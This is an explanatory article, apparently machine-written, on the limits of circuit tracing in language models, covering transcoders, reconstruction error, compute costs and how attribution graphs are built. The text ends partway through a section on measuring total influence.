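# The limits of circuit tracing in language models: proxy models, unexplained computation and the cost of long inputs

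## What circuit tracing does and where it falls short

Circuit tracing is a method for finding the internal steps by which a language model arrives at a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A researcher takes a short prompt and the word that the model produced next, and draws a graph showing which concepts became active inside the model, how they strengthened or weakened one another, and how that led to the word. However, the graph describes a version of the model in which one part has been replaced with something easier to read, and this replacement causes many of the method's weaknesses.

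The people who run a language model can see every number in it. They can read out its parameters (the values fixed in training) and record its activations (the values that arise while it processes one prompt). *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) compares their position to that of a neuroscientist who has a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron. A method like circuit tracing is still needed because these numbers alone do not explain how the model works, and they are of little use for predicting how it will respond to a new prompt.

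### Inside a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and produce one new token at a time. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, using a set of weights called the attention pattern to determine how much each position takes from each earlier one. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) part, usually called the MLP layer, transforms the vector at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

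Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write this, in slightly fuller notation, as

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_{\text{pre}}$ is the vector that enters the layer at one token position, the sum runs over the layer's attention heads (units that work in parallel), and $x_{\text{next}}$ is passed to the next layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream and say that layers read from it and write to it. Circuit tracing depends on splitting the stream into the contributions of individual layers, which is possible because everything in the stream got there by addition.

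### Features, and why a transcoder suits tracing

Neurons are poor units for an explanation, even though they seem like the natural choice. Many are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that this is partly due to superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads concepts across many neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) regard this mismatch between neurons and concepts as a major obstacle, especially in language models.

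Interpretability researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a direction in the model's vector space, or a unit in an added network, that is active on few inputs and ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) concede in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". In one example, Ameisen and colleagues group features under the basketball player Michael Jordan, but one of these features responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

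The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an added network that learns to rebuild one of the model's vectors from a few active features. With one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, a researcher gets a readable list of the features present at each point. To learn how a feature on the first list produced one on the second, the researcher still has to go through the layer's neurons. There may be too many neurons to trace, and the effect of each depends on the layer's other inputs.

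A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the same input, using only a few active features. Once trained, it can replace the layer.

Dunefsky and colleagues explain the advantage with surnames. Suppose that a feature for Polish surnames, present before an MLP layer, helps to activate some other feature after it. With SAEs, an experiment on one sentence can establish the link for that sentence. It leaves open whether English surnames would have the same effect, and whether there are sentences in which the Polish-surname feature is active and the later feature is not. Averaging over many sentences gives a more general picture but loses the information about any single one. With transcoders, the influence of an earlier feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ at the same token position splits into two factors:

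$$\text{influence of } s \text{ on } t = a_s \times (d_s \cdot e_t)$$

The first factor, $a_s$, is how active the earlier feature is on this prompt. The second is the match between $d_s$, the vector that the earlier feature writes to the residual stream, and $e_t$, the vector that determines what activates the later feature. This match depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. (Influence that travels between token positions also depends on the attention pattern, which complicates matters.)

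The fixed part is informative by itself. Dunefsky and colleagues took one early feature in GPT-2 small, an old, much-studied OpenAI model, and computed from the weights alone which tokens contribute to it most directly. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", fragments of European surnames, most of them Polish.

Transcoders would be much less useful for circuit tracing if their features were harder to understand than SAE features. The same researchers tested this by drawing 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both for layer 15 of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. They judged each feature by the texts that activated it most, without knowing which tool it came from. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. One transcoder feature and four SAE features made no sense to them, and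 they were unsure about the rest. The sample was small, came from one layer and was judged by the researchers themselves, so the result is only evidence that the two kinds of feature are roughly equally easy to understand. That is enough to support using transcoders, because the argument for them is that they make circuits easier to trace.

### One prompt, traced from start to finish

A language model could correctly complete the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin" by working in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Or it may have learned a direct association between the two cities from its training text. The output is the same either way, so reading it can't show how the model reached the answer.

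To trace the answer in Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, researchers first train transcoders to imitate the model's MLP layers, then replace those layers with them. They need to do this only once per model. The attention layers stay as they are.

Next, the researchers run the prompt and record which features become active at each token position. They then build a graph whose nodes are these active features, the prompt tokens, the candidate output tokens, and placeholders for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Each connection between two nodes has a number that measures how much one contributed directly to the other on this prompt. To keep these numbers well defined, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model.

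The raw graph is too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues mention millions of connections even for short prompts. An algorithm removes the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output. A person then labels the remaining features and merges those that play the same role, so that several features related to Texas become a single box marked "Texas".

The earlier steps all study the replacement model. In the last step, the researchers return to the original model, suppress or strengthen the features in a box, and check whether the other boxes and the output change as the graph predicts.

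Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind describe the Gemma graph in an article on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs. Features for Texas become active first, followed by features labelled "say Austin", which push the output towards that word. Alongside this two-step route, the graph contains paths that run directly from Dallas to Austin.

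Lindsey and colleagues had already found both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, and tested the longer one, using the nearly identical prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They fixed their feature labels and groups before measuring anything. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

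In the most telling experiment, the researchers took the features for California from a parallel prompt about Oakland, switched them on in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the features for Texas. The model answered "Sacramento". If its original answer, "Austin", had come only from a memorised link with Dallas, swapping the state should not have changed it. Swaps where the substitute was not a US state needed a stronger intervention.

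This is good evidence that the Texas step is real, but it does not show that the shortcut is inactive. Anthropic's public announcement of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), says that the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". But the graph supports the conclusion Lindsey and colleagues reach in their paper, that two-step reasoning coexists with shortcut reasoning.

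### Where the method came from

The idea of a transcoder existed before 2024, but Dunefsky and colleagues developed it and built a tracing procedure on it. They tried it on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Starting from one feature, they found the earlier features that had contributed most to it, then repeated the search from those.

Anthropic published two papers on 27 March 2025 that adopted the core of this procedure. In the methods paper, Ameisen and colleagues switched to cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They also built an interactive interface for exploring the graphs. In the companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features, and studied the Dallas question, rhyming poems, refusals,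 hallucinations and mental arithmetic.

Outsiders could not repeat that work, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. On 29 May 2025, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced an Anthropic library that let them try the method on other models, initially Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, where users have since generated more than 7,000 graphs. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a separate library. The interpretability company Goodfire wrote its own implementation and used it on GPT-2.

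According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, the replications reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs were generally sensible, with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces, but the models were small and the behaviours less interesting than those in Haiku. Several of the people making this assessment had also worked on the original papers. The replications establish that other groups can produce reasonable graphs with the procedure. They are weaker evidence that the graphs accurately describe the models, since every group relied on the same kind of replacement.

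### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to pin down. The team chose the prompts and judged for itself which insights were satisfying, so the figure can't be applied to everyday use of a model. The cases in the paper come from the successful quarter. The researchers describe them as a biased sample and as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. Even in these cases, they say, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

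A failed trace is also hard to interpret. In the study of rhyming poems, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. For the other half, they suggest that the model may not always plan, or that the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

The method works best on short prompts about familiar things, where the answer depends on one token. A trace always explains a single output token. For a refusal, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces back from the word "I", because Claude's training had taught it to open refusals with "I apologize". The method also works better when the interesting step happens in the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues found many of their graphs "essentially useless" when that step was choosing which earlier tokens to draw on, as when a model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question.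 They had similar trouble with a malware request written in scrambled spelling, where almost every node on the scrambled words was a placeholder for something the transcoder had missed. The method also struggles with answers that depend on a feature staying inactive, because the graph includes only active features by default.

Most of these failures come from three limits. First, the graph describes a proxy, which can reach the same output as the original model through different steps. Second, part of the original computation never appears in the graph in readable form, either because the transcoders failed to reproduce it or because the method holds it fixed. Third, tracing takes a lot of work. The replacement model has to be trained, and Anthropic estimated in 2025 that tracing a prompt of tens of words also takes a few hours of human effort. The reasoning that models write out before they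 answer can run to thousands of words.

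## Training the replacement model and measuring how well it matches

The transcoders' errors carry over into every graph, so researchers need to know how closely the replacement model matches the original. The two main ways to measure this are to compare the transcoders' outputs with those of the real MLP layers, and to run the replacement model by itself and count how often it predicts the same next token as the original. Published figures for the second measure range from 50% to almost 99%, but those two figures come from very different tests.

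### What a cross-layer transcoder computes

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the features at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream at that layer, $x^{\ell}$, separately for each token. Ameisen and colleagues compute their activations as

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ has one row per feature. Multiplying it by $x^{\ell}$ gives every feature a score, which is high when the residual stream points in the direction of that feature's row. JumpReLU keeps each score that exceeds its feature's learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Most scores fall below their thresholds, so $a^{\ell}$ is a long list of almost all zeros.

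The CLT then imitates the output of the MLP layer:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation and $y^{\ell}$, below, is the real output. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains the vectors that the features at layer $\ell'$ write at layer $\ell$. At layer 3, for example, the imitation is the sum of what the active features of layers 1, 2 and 3 write there. A feature has the same activation for every layer it writes to but a separate vector for each, so it can contribute different things at layers 3 and 10.

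A per-layer transcoder (PLT) keeps only the term in which $\ell'$ equals $\ell$:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, a^{\ell}$$

Each layer then has a transcoder of its own, and researchers can train one layer without the others.

### Two training goals that conflict

Training a CLT minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the imitation and the real output, added up over all $L$ layers:

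$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2$$

The sparsity loss penalises active features:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left( c \cdot \left\| W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell} \right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of features per layer and $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$. $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all the vectors that this feature writes, joined end to end, and the double bars denote its length. The product of this length and the activation measures how much the feature writes in total on this token. Without the length, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate. The function $\tanh$ rises almost in proportion to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. Researchers choose $c$, which sets how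 soon $\tanh$ levels off, and $\lambda$, which sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy.

Because of this levelling off, a clearly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the loss, however strong it is. Training therefore favours keeping it active on a token only if that lowers the squared error by more than $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ were zero, thousands of features could be active at once, which would improve the imitation but make the graph unreadable. If $\lambda$ were very large, all features would stay off and the imitation would be zero. At any value in between, the transcoder tends to drop contributions that are individually too small to offset this penalty, and these end up in the error.

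No formula gives the right balance. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for L0 values (the average number of features active per token) in the low hundreds, because these had given interpretable results in their graph interface. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later compared training sparser transcoders with removing more nodes from the finished graph. In their tests on GPT-2, it worked best to train transcoders with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then remove the excess.

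### One layer or many

The argument for letting features write to many layers is that transformers often have to write the same information repeatedly to keep it readable. In many models, the vectors in the residual stream grow exponentially longer from layer to layer, so later additions obscure earlier ones. A PLT needs a new feature for each repetition, whereas a CLT can handle all of them with one.

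Ameisen and colleagues compare a PLT and a CLT on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". The PLT graph contains a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, these collapse into features at layer 1. The shorter path is easier to read and has fewer places where a missing feature could break the trace. But if the original model builds up the concept step by step, the CLT graph leaves out part of the mechanism, which is one reason to test a trace on the original model.

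A CLT also needs more parameters than a set of PLTs with the same number of features. Its encoder is the same size, but it has about $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two using equal training compute and found that CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues instead roughly matched the number of parameters, giving the PLTs for GPT-2 four times as many features per layer. They found that CLTs generally had higher replacement scores, which measure how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt through features, but described the PLTs as "not dramatically worse". PLTs are therefore a reasonable choice for a group with few GPUs.

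Skip transcoders are PLTs with an additional linear map that runs directly from the MLP layer's input to its output, with no sparsity penalty. In the GPT-2 tests, they had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same sparsity, but their replacement scores were no better. A change in design can thus lower reconstruction error without making a graph easier to trace. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the extra map carries errors from earlier layers forward. On a Llama model with about a billion parameters, skip transcoders did have some advantage, though less than CLTs.

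*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, proposes an alternative to transcoders in which each unit is a linear transform and few units are active at a time. A transcoder feature always writes the same vectors in varying amounts, whereas what a linear transform writes also depends on the vector it receives. In principle, one transform could cover a family of related inputs that a transcoder would divide among many features. The results are preliminary and incomplete, so it is too early to say whether the design should replace transcoders.

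### How much the transcoders miss

Reconstruction error is the share of the MLP outputs' variation that the transcoders fail to reproduce. One common version, which researchers compute for each layer and then average over layers, is

$$\text{error}^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\| y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell} \|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\| y^{\ell} - \bar{y}^{\ell} \|^2\right]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens and $\bar{y}^{\ell}$ is the layer's average output. An error of 0% means a perfect imitation. A transcoder that ignored its input and always produced the average output would score 100%.

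Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the results for the largest CLT in each case:

| Model | Features in the CLT | Active features per token (L0) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The CLT for Haiku had three times as many features, more than twice as many active features, and about five times as much training text (16 billion tokens against 3 billion), but its error was still almost twice as high. The features that the researchers could inspect left more than a fifth of the variation in the production model's MLP outputs unexplained. The missing part may matter a great deal for one prompt and hardly at all for another, so this figure does not measure how much of the model's behaviour is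 unexplained.

### Controlling how many features are active

A sparsity penalty controls L0 only indirectly. Researchers choose $\lambda$, train the CLT and find out at the end how many features are active. If the number is wrong, they have to train again with a different $\lambda$. TopK avoids this search by keeping the $k$ highest-scoring features for each token and setting the others to zero. Accuracy still trades off against sparsity, but researchers set the sparsity directly by choosing $k$.

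Some layers are much harder to imitate than others, so in *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply TopK across the whole CLT rather than allowing every layer the same number of active features. They rank the features of all layers together and keep the highest-scoring ones. They tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and 36 layers. Each of their CLTs had 32,768 features per layer, and the target was 360 active features per token, or 10 per layer on average.

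They compared four methods on held-out text. One, BatchTopK, shares its budget across a batch of tokens as well as across layers. They counted a feature as "dead" if it had not been active in the last 8.2 million training tokens.

| Method | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a sparsity penalty | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.04% | not given |
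| TopK, same number in every layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| TopK, one budget for all layers | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |

BatchTopK did better during training, with an error of 26.98%. But it needs a batch to choose from, which it doesn't have in normal use, so the researchers had to give each feature a fixed threshold based on past batches. They could estimate a threshold only from batches in which the feature had been active. Since features tend to be active in bursts, the thresholds were too high and too few features passed them.

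The two TopK rows give the cleanest comparison because their CLTs differed only in how they selected features. Sharing the budget lowered the error by only 0.57 percentage points. The poor result for JumpReLU is harder to interpret. The penalty that Zhuo and colleagues used fades as L0 approaches its target, which left L0 stuck at 452, and two fifths of the features were dead. They note that JumpReLU takes repeated runs to tune. On the much smaller GPT-2, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues got their best CLT results with JumpReLU, using Anthropic's $\tanh$ penalty, though they too found that it needed more tuning than TopK. The two studies show that JumpReLU is difficult to train well, but not that a well-tuned JumpReLU CLT would lose to TopK on a model the size of Qwen3-8B.

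The layer-by-layer results matter more than the average to anyone reading a graph, because the average error of 27% understates how much is missing from the middle layers. When every layer had 10 active features, the error was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, rose above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and fell below 4% in the last layer. With a shared budget, the CLT activated more features in the middle of the model, up to 14.4 per token in layer 16, and fewer than one in layer 36. This reduced the error in the first 27 layers and increased it in the last nine. In layers 15 to 19, however, the error fell by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, so the CLT still missed more than 38% of the variation there. An analyst is likely to be looking at these middle layers, because Ameisen and colleagues commonly found the more abstract features there, which take the most work to label.

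The Qwen3 results are not directly comparable with the 21.7% for Haiku, because the models and training texts differ and the two groups may have normalised their errors differently. Zhuo and colleagues also excluded tokens with extremely large activations, almost all of them the first token of a text, from both training and evaluation.

### Larger dictionaries

The total set of features is often called a dictionary, and enlarging it is the most straightforward way to reduce the error. Zhuo and colleagues measured the effect by training separate CLTs with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer while holding the number of active features fixed. The error followed a power law:

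$$\text{error} \propto m^{-0.16}$$

where $m$ is the number of features per layer. Doubling the dictionary lowers the error by about 11% of its current value, for instance from 27% to about 24%. To halve the error, the dictionary would have to grow by a factor $r$ for which

$$r^{-0.16} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad r = 2^{1/0.16} = 2^{6.25} \approx 76$$

If this trend held, halving the error from 27% to 13.5% would take an increase from 32,768 features per layer to about 2.5 million, or 90 million in total. That is a 76-fold increase, while the experiments covered only a fourfold range of sizes. The error might level off earlier, or larger dictionaries might need more training text than the 3.2 billion tokens used for each of these CLTs.

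Allowing more active features helps even less. When Zhuo and colleagues varied the number between 5 and 20 per layer, the error scaled as that number to the power $-0.13$. If this relation held outside the tested range, halving the error would take about 200 times as many active features, which would make the resulting graph unreadable.

### Running the replacement by itself

Researchers measure reconstruction error while giving every transcoder the original model's activations. When the replacement model runs by itself, errors at one layer change the inputs to the next. Later transcoders then receive vectors unlike those in their training data, and the errors can build up.

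Ameisen and colleagues ran this harder test on their 18-layer model. They replaced the MLP layers with the largest CLT and made no corrections. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The prompts were random passages from the Pile, a public collection of texts, excluding books. The researchers kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. One prompt was a fragment of technical writing that ends "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled".

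The confidence limit makes the figure lower than it would be on ordinary text, because it removed easy cases that the replacement would probably have matched. Leaving out the original's wrong predictions may have raised the figure, because a model is often less confident when it is wrong, and a small error can then change its top prediction. So the 50% does not mean that the replacement would agree with the original on half of all tokens.

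*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how models store and retrieve facts for later use. It reports a much higher agreement of 98.7% for a different model, Qwen3-0.6B, with per-layer transcoders. The test used 50 prompts for each of three tasks, so the figure is equivalent to 148 matches out of 150.

Their prompts restricted the model's output far more than random passages would. Each ended with the beginning of a structured answer, so the model only had to supply the next word or value. In one task, the options were ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. A replacement model can be quite inaccurate and still pick the same one of four options as the original, especially if the original gives that option a much higher probability than the others.

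Mao and colleagues do not specify whether they ran the replacement model with the transcoders' errors added back. If they did, its outputs should have been identical to the original model's apart from rounding, and the 98.7% figure would not measure the quality of the transcoders. Even if they did not, the figure applies only to three narrow tasks. They use it to argue that poor transcoders cannot explain why they failed to find certain circuits in the smallest model, but the test is too easy to support that conclusion.

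Researchers can also train the replacement model directly to match the original's outputs, but this does not necessarily produce better graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues further trained skip transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement's predictions closer to the original's. This reduced the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions (which is zero for identical distributions) from 0.33 to 0.20 and hardly changed reconstruction error. But the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, meaning that a little less of the replacement's computation could be traced.

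When tracing a circuit, researchers add the replacement model's errors back for the prompt they are studying, so that its output matches the original model's exactly. A low match rate without these corrections suggests that the traces depend heavily on them.

### Parameters, memory and computing time

The main reason why CLTs are expensive is the decoder. A feature at layer 1 of a 36-layer model needs 36 output vectors, a feature at layer 2 needs 35, and a feature at layer 36 needs one. The number of decoder matrices is therefore

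$$36 + 35 + \dots + 1 = \frac{36 \times 37}{2} = 666$$

In general it is $L(L+1)/2$, which grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. For the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B, each matrix links 32,768 features to a residual stream that is 4,096 numbers wide, a width that Mao and colleagues also list for this model. The parameter count follows:

| Part of the CLT | Calculation | Parameters |
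|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 36 × 32,768 × 4,096 | about 4.8 billion |
| Decoder | 666 × 32,768 × 4,096 | about 89.4 billion |
| Total | | about 94 billion |

The replacement for the MLP layers is therefore almost 12 times as large as the entire 8-billion-parameter model. A set of PLTs with the same number of features would have fewer than 10 billion parameters. If the CLT's dictionary were 76 times as large, as in the example above, the CLT would have about 7 trillion parameters.

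All of these parameters must be in memory during training, because all layers of a CLT are trained together. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues recommend storing each parameter in 16 bits and the two running averages that the usual training algorithm keeps for it in 32 bits each. For 94 billion parameters, this takes about 940 gigabytes, not counting the data passing through the CLT. They have had some success with more compact formats, but training still has to be spread over many GPUs that constantly exchange data.

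The amount of computation depends on the number of features and the length of training. Ameisen and colleagues give rough estimates for two of Google's open models, in hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia:

| Model | Features in the CLT | Training tokens | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 |

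The larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters, but its CLT would take 18 times as long to train. Both training times are for a single run that uses half of the GPU's theoretical speed. They exclude failed runs and searches for good settings, which can multiply the total GPU time when L0 is hard to control.

Researchers usually save the model's activations as training data and shuffle them, so that each training step mixes tokens from many texts. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues put the storage needed at more than 130 terabytes for 1 billion tokens from a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Groups without that much space can keep a smaller, constantly refilled buffer. It is unclear how much shuffling matters. Ameisen and colleagues got significantly worse results without it, while the later replication found little effect on the final transcoders.

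Better engineering has made training considerably faster. Only 360 features are active on each token, so most of the decoder is irrelevant to it. Zhuo and colleagues therefore rewrote the training step so that GPUs exchange and process only the active features. TopK makes this simple because the number of active features is always the same. On 128 GPUs, the time per step fell from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, a 2.9-fold speed-up. At that speed, with 8,192 tokens per step, a full run of 3.2 billion tokens would take about 39 hours, or roughly 4,900 GPU-hours. Zhuo and colleagues still say they did not train larger CLTs because of the computation required.

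### Which transcoders are openly available

Few groups can afford such training, so what outsiders can trace depends largely on which transcoders others have released. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides skip transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's (2025) promotional description of the release as "full coverage at scale" is therefore accurate only for the per-layer tools.

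*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides an open library for training CLTs that divides the features among GPUs, compresses the stored activations and computes the graphs. The paper still says that training and analysing CLTs takes a lot of computing resources because of their parameter count and memory use, and it leaves the release of CLTs for larger models to future work.

Zhuo and colleagues have since released the weights of their CLT for Qwen3-8B, which appears to be the largest open-weight model with a public CLT. This CLT has about 1.2 million features in total, far fewer than the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anyone who wants to trace a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model has to use per-layer transcoders or pay to train a CLT.

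## Building an attribution graph and measuring what it leaves unexplained

Once a researcher has transcoders for a model, they can trace a particular prompt to produce an attribution graph, the kind of graph described in the first section. The transcoders' errors have their own nodes in the graph, so the researcher can calculate how much of the influence on the output starts with these errors. Zhuo and colleagues found that it was 38% on average in their tests on Qwen3-8B-Base.

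### A version of the model for one prompt

The replacement model from the previous section often predicts a different token from the original. Researchers therefore draw the graph from a corrected version, the local replacement model, which they build anew for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and its normalisation denominators. (Before each attention or MLP layer, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its current size, and this divisor is the denominator.) From here on, they hold the attention patterns and denominators fixed at the recorded values.
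2. They replace every MLP layer with its transcoder.
3. At every layer and token position, they add back whatever the transcoder missed, as a constant vector.

In the notation of the previous section, the constant for layer $\ell$ is the difference between the real MLP output and its imitation:

$$\epsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} + \epsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell}$$

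The local replacement model's output therefore equals the original's. Both models start with the same token vectors, and the first attention layer moves the same information in both because its attention pattern is fixed. The imitation plus the error equals the real MLP output, so both models pass the same residual stream to the second layer. The same argument applies to every remaining layer.

The local replacement model matches the original perfectly no matter how good its transcoders are. If they always output zero, their errors would equal the entire MLP outputs and the match would still be perfect, but the graph would contain no features. The match is therefore no evidence that anyone has understood the computation, and an analyst has to check how much of the computation the errors account for.

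The match also holds only for the prompt in question. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models plan ahead, stresses that the errors are specific to one input, so the corrected model is too. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point, stays close nearby and becomes less accurate further away.

Even on the same prompt, the constants stop being correct once a researcher changes something inside the model. Suppressing a feature, for example, changes the inputs to later MLP layers, and the transcoders then make different errors. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests this directly for graphs built from sparse autoencoders. Its predictions of an intervention's effects were still wrong when they used the exact new values of the later features but kept the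 old errors, so better features alone would not have made them accurate.

### Four kinds of node

An attribution graph contains:

- **Token nodes**, one for each token in the prompt. Papers usually call them embedding nodes, after the vector with which a token enters the model.
- **Feature nodes**, one for each feature active at a given position. A feature that is active on three tokens has three nodes.
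- **Error nodes**, one for each layer and token position, which hold the constants from step 3.
- **Output nodes**, one for each likely next token. The value of an output node is the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

Token nodes and error nodes have only outgoing connections. Token nodes need no incoming ones because the computation begins with the prompt. Error nodes have none because the method does not explain what produced them, even though each stands for a real computation on the residual stream that had its own causes. The earlier procedure by Dunefsky and colleagues had no error nodes, which made it harder to see how much was missing.

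Error nodes make up about 9% of the nodes in graphs built with the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained with a shared budget, but they are the source of 38% of the influence on the output. These CLTs have 360 active features per token, and the model has 36 layers, so a 20-token prompt produces about 7,200 feature nodes and 720 error nodes. Each error node contains everything the CLT failed to reproduce from one layer at one token position, which may be a mixture of many unrelated things.

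### What a connection measures

For two features at the same token position, the first section gave the weight of a connection as $a_s \times (d_s \cdot e_t)$. Ameisen and colleagues generalise this to features that write at several layers and to information that attention carries between positions. The match between two vectors becomes a more general linear effect of the source on the target, $w_{s \to t}$:

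$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell} \; e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the vector that determines what activates the target. The sum runs from the source's layer, $\ell_s$, up to but not including the target's layer, $\ell_t$. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ describes how a vector written at the source's position arrives at the target's position. It includes every route through the residual stream and the attention heads, but excludes routes through other MLP layers. Influence that passes through another feature shows up as two connections, one into that feature and one out of it.

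$J_{\ell}$ is an ordinary matrix only because the attention patterns and the denominators are fixed. If they varied, doubling what a feature writes would not necessarily double what arrives later, and there would be no single correct way to divide the credit. Fixing them also means that the graph shows what moved between positions but not why it moved.

The weight has the same form for a token node or an error node, except that the node's own vector replaces the feature's activation and the vectors the feature writes. Researchers can therefore calculate an error's effect on a feature precisely, even though nobody knows what the error represents.

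Since everything between the features is linear, the weights of the connections into a feature add up exactly to that feature's score before its threshold. If the score is 4, the graph might attribute 3 to a token and 1 to an error. This is an advantage over methods that only rank components by importance. But the attribution is exact only for the local replacement model, and the original model may compute the same values in another way.

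### From direct connections to total influence

A token near the start of the prompt may have little direct effect on the output and a large effect through a chain of features. To measure both, Ameisen and colleagues first convert the weights into shares. They take the absolute value of each weight and divide it by the total for the node that receives it, so that the shares entering each node sum to 1. (They mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative.)

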